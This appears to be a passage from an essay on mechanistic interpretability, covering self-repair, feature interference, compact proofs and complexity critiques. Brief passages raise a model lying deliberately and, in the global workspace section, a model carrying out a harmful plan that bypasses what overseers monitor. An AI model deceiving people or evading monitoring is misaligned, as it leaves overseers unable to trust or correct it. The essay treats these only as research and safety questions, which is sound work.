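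Part of this repair comes from rescaling rather than backup. Before a model calculates its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number that reflects the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Suppose the right answer has a score of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5, and removing the head increases what is left by 2%. That leaves 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough.

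Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally offset some of the head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3, because the neuron's subtraction disappears too. A few such neurons often account for much of the repair, but they differ between prompts. In one model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation and follows no simple rule.

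Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does follow one. They asked four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply removing the signal in these neurons, the researchers varied its strength. A dose of +1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral between true and false, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured how much various later neurons and similar small units contributed to the right answer:

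contribution = constant + γ × dose

Here γ is a fixed number for each unit. Of the 81 units, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and it was negative for 52 of them. These 52 are counterweights, which oppose the answer more when the signal is strong and less when it is weak. On this account, when researchers ablate a neuron, they see a counterweight opposing the answer less, not a unit switching on. This requires the line to be roughly straight, and lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well.

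This makes it easier to work out the whole from its parts, because what looked like an adaptive response is a fixed connection. Ahmad and colleagues could estimate from the weights alone which connections would be strongest, though not their exact strength. But they studied only one task, and chose units whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsehood. The effects also weren't always additive. In models with two main neurons, slightly weakening both changed the counterweights by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each one separately.

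Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to rescaling. This may not contradict Rushing and Nanda's much higher estimate, since replacing a signal with its opposite need not shrink the residual stream as removing a head does. Ahmad and colleagues' account is harder to reconcile with the idea of dormant backups. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name circuit followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights, so they were active before any ablation.

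Parts also counteract one another when nobody has altered the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, whereas unrelated outputs would average about zero. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

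Someone could correctly describe what a layer writes and still be wrong about what later layers receive. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. They didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, the model in which researchers have studied backup heads most closely, so GPT-2 may not be typical of how layers combine.

### Interference between features

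Superposition creates further interactions, many of which may serve no purpose. When one weight stands for 25 connections between two polysemantic neurons, only one of them may be useful, but the same weight also creates the other 24.

Describing a model in terms of features separates the meanings but leaves unwanted connections between features. Features in superposition are not exactly perpendicular, so an active feature slightly affects many unrelated later features. Researchers call these accidental connections interference weights.

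Interference weights are less of a problem in an attribution graph, because most features are inactive on any one prompt and contribute nothing. But to get one account that covers all inputs, researchers would have to start from the weights, which include connections between features that never occur together in ordinary text. A strong connection from a feature for Texas to one for sheet music, for example, might never affect anything. The weights don't show which connections these are, so researchers also need to know which features tend to be active together.

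An account that leaves out such connections can describe the model's usual behaviour very well. But the connections may matter if someone deliberately combines features in ways ordinary text never does, so a guarantee about all inputs has to cover them.

A simple calculation shows how much this changes. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 1/64. Suppose 225 features are active, and each pushes some unrelated feature up or down by 1/64 at random. Most of the pushes cancel, so the total is typically

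√225 × 1/64 ≈ 0.23

But if they all push the same way, the total is

225 × 1/64 ≈ 3.5

The worst case is 15 times the typical one, and the ratio grows as more features become active.

### Proving how well a model performs

The strictest way to test whether a model's behaviour can be derived from its parts is to ask for a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP block. The researchers trained 151 of them, which gave the right answer 99.92% of the time on average.

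The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so in the list 5, 20, 9, 12, the 20 gets about 20,000 times as much attention as the 12.

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some figure. Each proof combines a program that calculates this figure from the model's weights with a mathematical argument that the figure can never exceed the true accuracy. They measure a proof's length by how much calculation the program needs.

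The longest proof uses no understanding of the model. It runs the model on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million, and counts the right answers. The result is exact, but the method quickly becomes impractical for longer lists, since there are more than 10¹⁸ lists of ten numbers.

A shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average of what it reads at each position. Take the list 5, 20, 9, 12 again. The proof keeps the 12 in the last position, because the head attends from there, and keeps 20 as the largest number. Suppose the model is right whenever the other positions contain only 5s, 12s and 20s, and also whenever they contain only 9s, 12s and 20s. Then it must also be right when they contain both a 5 and a 9, because averaging can't produce a mistake absent from all the simpler cases. So the program only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. As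 lists get longer, the work grows with the square of the length instead of exponentially.

Some proofs are even shorter because they use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume that the model receives whichever would do the most harm.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy proved |
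|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but bounding related quantities separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less calculation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It proves that the model gets every list it covers right. It leaves about 5% of lists undecided, although the models get nearly all of those right too.

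The last two rows show one reason why short proofs are weaker. Suppose one part of a model contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0. But if we work out the minimum for each part separately, we get 0 for the first and −10 for the second, so we can prove only that the total is at least −10. Both minimums are correct, but adding them ignores the fact that the two parts always cancel. Gross and colleagues use a trick that keeps some of these relations between parts, which doubles the accuracy they can prove.

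More accurate explanations also give tighter bounds. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds were tighter for models that fit this assumption more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats short proofs as a way to test any explanation of how a network works for both accuracy and simplicity.

Later work includes papers by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that learn group operations. Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had explained networks trained on this kind of task differently. Proofs are well suited to comparing such explanations because a proof must account for the worst case in whatever an explanation leaves out, while an ablation can seem to support an incomplete explanation.

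### Errors without a pattern

This strictness also creates the method's main problem. The rule that attention depends on size is a very good approximation, since the corresponding pattern in the attention weights is about 620 times as strong as the next one. These weights are the product of several smaller matrices. Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof further by approximating each matrix separately, which left a small error in each. The errors hardly matter in the real model, but the proof had to allow for the worst way they could combine. That worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the resulting bound on accuracy was useless.

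The researchers call this structureless noise. It resembles the 225 pushes above, which nearly cancel in practice, though nobody knows why they must. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, researchers could understand every meaningful part of a network and still be unable to prove much about the whole. Gross and colleagues found this problem in a network with one layer and one head, whereas large language models have dozens of layers.

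They suggest looking for typical-case estimates instead of worst-case proofs. For instance, one could assume that unexplained errors are independent unless there is reason to think otherwise. In the earlier example, this would give 0.23 instead of 3.5. Such estimates could be very useful for predicting how a model usually behaves, but they would be least reliable when someone is searching for inputs that make the errors reinforce one another.

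### What it would take to show "never"

Olah hopes to show that a model never lies by first enumerating its features, since the space of possible activations is far too large to search. This requires features that researchers can reason about independently.

Interactions between features make this much harder. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs. A computer that checked a billion pairs per second would finish in about five days, but checking every set of three at the same rate would take about 140,000 years. Hundreds of features are active on a typical token, so interactions may involve even larger sets. Researchers can therefore enumerate interactions only if they can show that most combinations don't need checking.

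The list of features would also have to be more complete than any existing one. It would need to include features that only very rare inputs activate, and leave no reconstruction error, since the behaviour could depend on whatever the list misses. Researchers would need to explain how the model chooses where to attend, and work out the most that features could interfere with each other in combinations nobody has seen. They would also have to define lying in terms of features.

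Some guarantees don't require any of this. For instance, an ordinary one-layer transformer can't form induction heads, whatever its weights are, because an induction head needs an earlier layer. This kind of argument works when every route to a behaviour passes through something researchers can check. Such bottlenecks are probably rare in large models, since each layer can read what all the earlier ones have added to the residual stream.

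Olah notes that the problem might be slightly easier because researchers may only need to rule out deliberate failures. Lying on purpose presumably takes an organised mechanism, which random errors are unlikely to produce. If so, a proof might not have to assume the worst about all the structureless noise in a model. It would still have to show that the noise could never activate a mechanism for lying that the model had already learned. Olah also says it is very unclear how to define a deliberate failure precisely enough to prove something about it.

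## Does complexity rule the inference out?

Better tools might solve many of the problems with inferring a whole model from its parts, but some critics think the inference fails for a more basic reason. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that scientists don't explain such systems by starting from their smallest parts. They want researchers to put less effort into mechanistic interpretability, but not to abandon it.

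Their essay combines several arguments that, if sound, would prove different things. For instance, an argument could rule out any guarantee about a model even though a catalogue of the model's parts would still be useful.

### Emergence

Hendrycks and Hiscott define a complex system as one with huge numbers of components and countless weak, nonlinear connections between them. Such systems have emergent properties, which appear only when enough components come together. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behavior by adding up the contributions of individual neurons.

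Emergence means that we can't study each part alone and add up the results, as self-repair shows. But emergent properties can still have explanations. For example, neither a previous-token head nor an induction head can continue the sequence A B C A B by itself. Together they can, and researchers can explain exactly how.

The physicist Philip Anderson gave the classic version of the argument in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that the same fundamental laws govern everything, including our minds, but denied that someone who knew those laws could use them to reconstruct the rest of science. He concluded that psychology isn't just applied biology. His main example was broken symmetry, in which a large collection of simple objects loses a symmetry that the laws governing it have. The atoms in a crystal, for instance, sit at particular points, even though the laws of physics are the same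 at every point in space.

Similarly, without running the training, nobody could deduce which frequencies a network that adds numbers on a circle will use. But interpretability researchers can look at the trained network instead. Anderson's argument is a good reason not to expect to deduce everything else about a model from an account of its neurons, but it doesn't count against studying the model at several levels and using each level to check the others.

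In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) raise the same worry about neural networks. They warn that low-level explanations may be hard or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones, and point out that nobody knows in general whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from particle physics. But they think researchers may be able to overcome this limit.

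Olah wants researchers to be able to use circuits to check higher-level claims about networks, but doesn't expect them to do all their work at this lowest level. Programmers seldom think in machine instructions, and mathematicians seldom argue from axioms, but both can do so when they need to check a claim.

Olah also hopes that the lower level will predict where higher-level theories fail. The ideal gas law describes the pressure of a gas without mentioning individual molecules, and it works well until the gas condenses into a liquid. Explaining why it fails there requires a theory of molecules. Olah suggests a parallel in scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from quantities such as the computing power used to train it. An early study of these laws found a lump in an otherwise smooth curve where the models went from one layer to two. Induction heads probably explain the lump, because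 a one-layer model can't form them.

### How strongly do the parts interact?

A complex system can still divide into parts that people can study separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each subsystem and weak between subsystems.

His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles in each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures will change next.

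This makes the building much easier to study. Ten rooms with ten cubicles each contain 4,950 pairs of cubicles, but someone who treats each room as a unit has to consider only 450 pairs of cubicles within rooms and 45 pairs of rooms. This simplification depends on the rooms interacting weakly, since otherwise the details of each cubicle would matter throughout the building.

There is some evidence that neural networks have this kind of structure. Olah describes image models that split into separate branches for some of their layers. Related neurons gathered in the same branch without being assigned to it. A small experiment found similar groupings in the weights of a network without branches, but the pattern broke down in later layers, probably because of superposition. Olah gives no equivalent result for language models.

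The residual stream is a reason for doubt because it lets every component potentially influence every later one. Simon found something similar in the economy. Most industries interact strongly with only a few others, but consumers buy from nearly all of them, so he had to modify his account to give consumption a special role. It may still be possible to divide up a system with a shared channel if few components respond to any particular signal in it. But interference between features creates many weak connections, and these can matter when their effects are all in the same direction.

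Simon also had an explanation for why nearly decomposable systems are common in nature. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. If a customer interrupts the first watchmaker, his unfinished watch falls apart. The second builds stable units of about ten parts and combines them into larger ones, so an interruption undoes only the unit he is working on. With a 1% chance of interruption for each part added, the first needs thousands of times as long to finish a watch. Evolution should therefore favour systems made of stable subsystems.

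This argument doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together and pausing it doesn't undo earlier progress. Olah speculates that a model may need simple circuits as stepping stones to complicated ones, which would make training more like the second watchmaker. But Şahin and colleagues found that few-shot abilities could develop with hardly any induction heads, so at least one proposed stepping stone seems unnecessary.

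Simon acknowledged that his examples might be a biased sample. People may fail to notice or understand systems that don't divide into parts, so the systems they do understand will tend to be decomposable. The same applies to circuits that researchers choose because they look clear.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, reply that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that only a serious attempt to decompose a given network can show how far it divides into parts. They are more optimistic about networks than about brains because researchers know a network's architecture, training data and every weight, can repeat any experiment exactly, and can design networks to be easier to study. These are large advantages, but knowing every weight doesn't weaken the interactions between them.

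### Can an explanation be short enough to understand?

The next objection is about size. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the weights of today's most advanced models take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte and about a billion times smaller. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what a model does, we could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in a picture, people would have solved the problem long ago.

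Complexity is a good argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but few people need to do that. A description can be much shorter than the thing it describes if the thing contains repetition. Simon, for example, describes all 64 letters of an eight-by-eight grid with 35 symbols by naming the blocks that recur. If a system has no such regularities, its shortest description is the system written out in full.

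Kästner and Crook argue that recurring patterns greatly reduce a neural network's effective complexity, so nobody has to study the 175 billion parameters of a model like GPT-3 one at a time. The curve circuit in InceptionV1 has more than 50,000 parameters, but researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

At four bytes per parameter, the curve circuit takes up about 200 kilobytes, while a description of it in a few sentences takes up a few hundred bytes. If researchers could write an explanation of a one-terabyte model that was 1,000 times shorter than the model, it would take up a gigabyte, roughly as much text as a thousand long books. Nobody could keep that in mind, but people could look up the parts they needed, as doctors and lawyers do. That ratio is optimistic, since curve detectors are probably among the easiest parts of any network to describe.

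A short explanation of a model doesn't imply that a much smaller model could do the same job, because the explanation can leave out details that the model needs to work. For example, "This block stores the city that each landmark is in" could be true and useful, but you couldn't use it to work out which city the Colosseum is in.

How much an interpretation of a network can leave out depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse the view that we can only interpret a network at some chosen level of precision. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly in one direction can tolerate far more missing detail than someone who wants a guarantee.

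They also think a network that performs well on new examples must have regularities to explain. A network can memorise random labels, which give it nothing to generalise from, but to generalise it must learn some of the structure in its data. People might not be able to understand what it learned, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if it matters to a model's computation but nobody can translate it into human terms. Interpretability depends on such concepts being rare or unimportant, an assumption they call explanatory optimism. They offer no arguments for it and invite others to prove or refute it.

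Hendrycks and Hiscott are pessimistic about this assumption. A driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over another, because countless small influences affected the choice. An AI model's decisions might also have too many causes to list briefly. However, researchers can study a network from outside even if it can't explain itself. Kästner and Crook add that scientists can invent concepts when they lack them. Few people would have thought of high-low frequency detectors before researchers found them in image models, but the idea is easy to understand. This is encouraging, though the concepts in an image model's early layers may be much easier to understand than those a language model uses to write a legal argument.

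### When exceptions cancel the savings

A simple calculation shows how much repetition could help. Suppose a model has a million units, which might be neurons or features, and they fall into 1,000 families. Researchers study one typical member of each family, plus every member that behaves differently from the rest:

units to study = number of families + share of exceptions × number of units

| Share of exceptions | Typical members | Exceptions | Total |
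|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50,000 | 51,000 |

Grouping components into families reduces the work by a factor of 1,000 if there are no exceptions, but only by a factor of about 20 if 5% of components are exceptions. Nearly all the remaining work is then on the exceptions, so finding larger families hardly helps. Merging the 1,000 families into 100 would save only 900 of the 51,000 studies.

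The exceptions might have structure of their own. If 45,000 of the 50,000 exceptions fell into 500 smaller families, researchers would need to study only 6,500 units. But the share of exceptions may also be higher than 5%. Two of the three character-counting features that Gurnee and colleagues compared in Claude 3.5 Haiku would count as exceptions.

The calculation also assumes that researchers know which members are exceptions. If 5% of a family of 1,000 are exceptions, a random sample of 60 members has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If there is only one exception, the chance is 6%. Finding rare exceptions therefore takes much more work than studying them. Researchers would need to test every member automatically for the kind of difference that matters.

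### The loss of edge cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott think much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers. Any explanation short enough to understand will leave out many of these edge cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warns that looking for explanations can make people notice general patterns and overlook exceptions.

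This objection is a serious problem for guarantees, because an account that is right about almost every query can still be wrong about all the dangerous ones. It doesn't undermine a catalogue of parts, or predictions about ordinary inputs, but I don't think anyone has a complete answer to it.

Studying a mechanism can reveal edge cases that ordinary tests miss, which partly answers this question. Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. When researchers stuck a paper label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Normal reliability testing hadn't predicted this. Researchers also found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding makes the mistake easy to understand and suggests others to look for. A similar weakness in a system that scans airport luggage for weapons could be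 very dangerous.

Higher-level theories also miss edge cases. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a theory that would describe training and networks through broad statistics, as physics describes a gas. They hope it will complement mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. The theory would deliberately give up detail for insight, and would aim to predict the average case accurately rather than bound the worst case. That seems sensible for predicting how training will go, but it won't help much with a rare input that makes a model behave dangerously.

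### Are there any shortcuts?

An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working out its position on every day in between. For some other systems, the only way to find out what they will do is to run them or simulate every step. These systems are called computationally irreducible. Some people argue that advanced AI systems will be like this, so studying their parts could never replace running them.

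This hardly matters for a single answer from a language model, because running the model takes little computation. It matters more for claims about many inputs, and for AI agents, whose actions affect what they encounter next. If an agent takes 50 steps and its surroundings can respond to each in just two ways, there are about 10¹⁵ possible sequences of events, too many to check without a shortcut.

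Nobody has shown that large models lack useful shortcuts, and the short proofs by Gross and colleagues show that some small models have them. Errors with no pattern weakened those proofs, as one would expect if some aspects of a network had a shortcut and others didn't.

A system can also be predictable in broad outline even when its details are not. An ecologist may be able to predict roughly which species will make up a forest without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap. But a broad prediction like this is not enough for a guarantee, which has to cover every case.

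But we can establish some claims about every case without following the details. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines however complicated they are, and the architecture of a one-layer transformer rules out induction heads. If a model were irreducible, some guarantees would therefore still be possible, but they would have to come from constraints like these, because tracing everything the model might do would take too long.

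### Starting from higher levels

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons instead of explaining individual neurons or circuits. Hendrycks helped to develop this approach. In a simple version, researchers collect a model's activations on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as honesty, and calculate

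direction = average activation on honest prompts − average activation on dishonest prompts

They can then add this direction to the model's activations and see whether its answers become more honest. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that researchers have used such methods to make models more honest, remove dangerous knowledge from them and help them resist attacks. These methods don't require knowing which circuits produce the direction.

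They also point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, and argue that this shows the organisation of the parts matters more than the parts themselves. This is a fair point, but researchers who study self-repair have begun to explain this robustness in terms of particular neurons and heads.

Top-down methods have to pass the same tests of generalisation as circuits. If the honest prompts were also more polite, the direction might represent politeness, and anyone relying on it could miss a polite lie. Olah's main reason for starting from small parts is that top-down searches are prone to this kind of mistake, since a network computes many things that correlate with whatever a researcher expects to find. Bottom-up work can also go wrong this way, as the study of BERT showed. However researchers find a direction, they need to test it on different kinds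 of text and in situations where the plausible explanations predict different results.

The two approaches are closer than the dispute suggests. Kästner and Crook include representation engineering in mechanistic interpretability because they define the field as the search for a system's functional organisation. For them, a component can be anything that performs a function, including a pattern spread over thousands of neurons. They object to applying isolated tools to isolated questions without working out how the answers fit together.

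Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that more than a decade of interpretability research has produced almost no practical returns. For example, saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a model's decision. A 2020 study found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values, so they can't have shown much about what the model had learned. More recently, Google DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority after disappointing results, including a test in which a simple baseline detected harmful intent in users' requests better than SAEs did. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the BERT and Chinchilla studies.

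This record is a reason to doubt confident promises and to compare new methods with simple ones, but it doesn't show that parts can't explain wholes. Saliency maps don't identify a network's parts, and an SAE can reveal something true about a model even if it is worse than a simple classifier at detecting harmful requests. Calling the returns "roughly nonexistent" is also too harsh if understanding counts as a return, given what researchers have learned about induction heads and curve detectors.

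### Network motifs in biology

Biologists have already tried to learn about large networks by cataloguing small patterns. In *Network Motifs*, Milo and colleagues (2002) counted patterns of a few connected nodes in networks from several fields, including gene regulation and nervous systems. They compared each count with the counts in randomised networks whose nodes had the same numbers of connections:

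score = (count in the real network − average random count) / standard deviation of the random counts

Patterns with high scores are called network motifs. A well-known one is the feedforward loop, in which A affects C both directly and through B. Suppose A and B are proteins that must both be present to switch on gene C, and B takes several minutes to build up after A appears. C then switches on only if A lasts long enough for B to build up, so the loop can filter out brief signals.

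A catalogue of motifs is much shorter than a map of every connection, and it gave biologists specific ideas to test. But a motif's function can't be reliably read from its shape. Ingram and colleagues (2006) simulated another common motif, the bi-fan, in which two genes each regulate the same two others. They varied details such as reaction rates and how the two inputs combined. The motif had no characteristic behaviour and could even respond in opposite ways with different settings.

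This criticism applies less to the motifs that Olah and colleagues describe. "Unioning over cases" specifies what the neurons detect and which connections are positive or negative, as well as which neurons connect. Researchers also know every weight in a neural network, whereas biologists often lack measurements of reaction rates. But even with exact weights, finding the same wiring in two places isn't enough to show that both circuits do the same thing.

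An informal 2026 proposal applies the biologists' method to attribution graphs. It counts how often each pattern of connections among three nodes occurs, then compares the counts with those in randomised graphs where influence still runs only from earlier to later layers. In a trial on 99 graphs, feedforward loops were more common than expected by chance in every graph. The two routes from Dallas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues traced form such a loop.

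Such counts are quick to make and could help researchers find unusual graphs to inspect by hand, but they reveal little about what a model is doing. The overall pattern of motifs was very similar for arithmetic, computer code and safety-related prompts, even though the model must do quite different things on them. Some of the similarity may come from how researchers build the graphs. A feature can influence any later layer directly through the residual stream, so when feature A affects B and B affects C, A often has a direct route to C as well. The graphs also leave out how attention patterns form, so motif counts can't include that step.

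### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a microprocessor with about 3,500 transistors that ran early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know how the chip works, so the researchers could compare what the methods suggested with the truth.

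They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and disabled each transistor in turn. For a little under half of the transistors, this had no effect on any game, and for a similar number it stopped all three. Some of the rest mattered for only one game. A transistor that mattered only for Donkey Kong performs a simple logical operation that the other games happen not to need in the same way. A neuroscientist who found such a component in a brain might mistake it for one specific to Donkey Kong.

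Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity was related to the brightness of the picture on the screen. Some were strongly related to it, although they had no direct role in determining it. Their other methods revealed real patterns, such as signals linked to the chip's clock, but didn't show how the chip processes information. They concluded that more data wouldn't solve the problem, because they already had complete data.

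This is a reason for caution about ablation and correlation, because a component can be necessary for only one of the tasks tested and still have no special connection to it. Interpretability researchers risk wrongly inferring such a connection when they find that removing a head harms one task more than another.

But the chip is also evidence that complex systems can be explained. Engineers understand it very well as a series of levels, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form larger units such as adders and registers, and these units carry out instructions. Jonas and Kording's methods failed to recover these levels. Researchers who study neural networks also have other methods. For example, Cammarata and colleagues worked out the algorithm behind curve detectors from the weights and rebuilt it by hand.

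Two differences make neural networks harder to understand than the chip. First, engineers designed the chip in levels, but nobody designed the internal organisation of a language model. Second, Donkey Kong is a separate program stored in memory, so someone can understand the chip perfectly without knowing how the game works. In a language model, the same weights contain both general machinery, such as heads that copy text, and most of what the model has learned about the world. Understanding the general machinery might therefore leave most of the model's particular behaviour unexplained.

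### Levels between neurons and behaviour

If neurons are too small to explain a large model and its behaviour is too broad, researchers can look for structures in between. Olah compares the study of circuits to an anatomy that has examined only tiny veins, and asks whether networks also have structures like a heart or a respiratory system. Rooms are an intermediate level in Simon's building, and someone who knows a room's temperature doesn't need to know the temperature of every cubicle in it.

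In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported evidence for a possible example, a global workspace in language models. In cognitive science, a global workspace is a limited store of information that many separate processes can use. If a model's reasoning passes through a space like this, researchers could learn a lot by reading its contents, without explaining every component that writes to it. For safety, they would also need to know what can bypass it, because a model that could carry out a harmful plan without using the workspace would look harmless to anyone monitoring only the workspace.

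Researchers also disagree about how complete an explanation to aim for. In late 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In its new approach, which it called pragmatic, researchers start with a concrete problem that matters for safety, try simple methods first, and measure progress on tasks whose results they can check. This approach depends less on inferring the whole from its parts, because a method can be useful for one problem even if most of the model remains unexplained.

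Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's paper about weight-sparse models, defended the more ambitious goal of fully understanding how networks work. He argued that researchers were finding simpler circuits and testing more rigorously whether those circuits matched what the model does. The ambitious approach helps when conditions change, because someone who knows why a method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working. But nobody knows whether the approach can succeed for a large model, or how long it would take.

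In practice, the same experiment can serve both programmes. Gao and colleagues' study of the bracket circuit was ambitious, but it led to a prediction about ordinary models that anyone could check without accepting the rest of their account.
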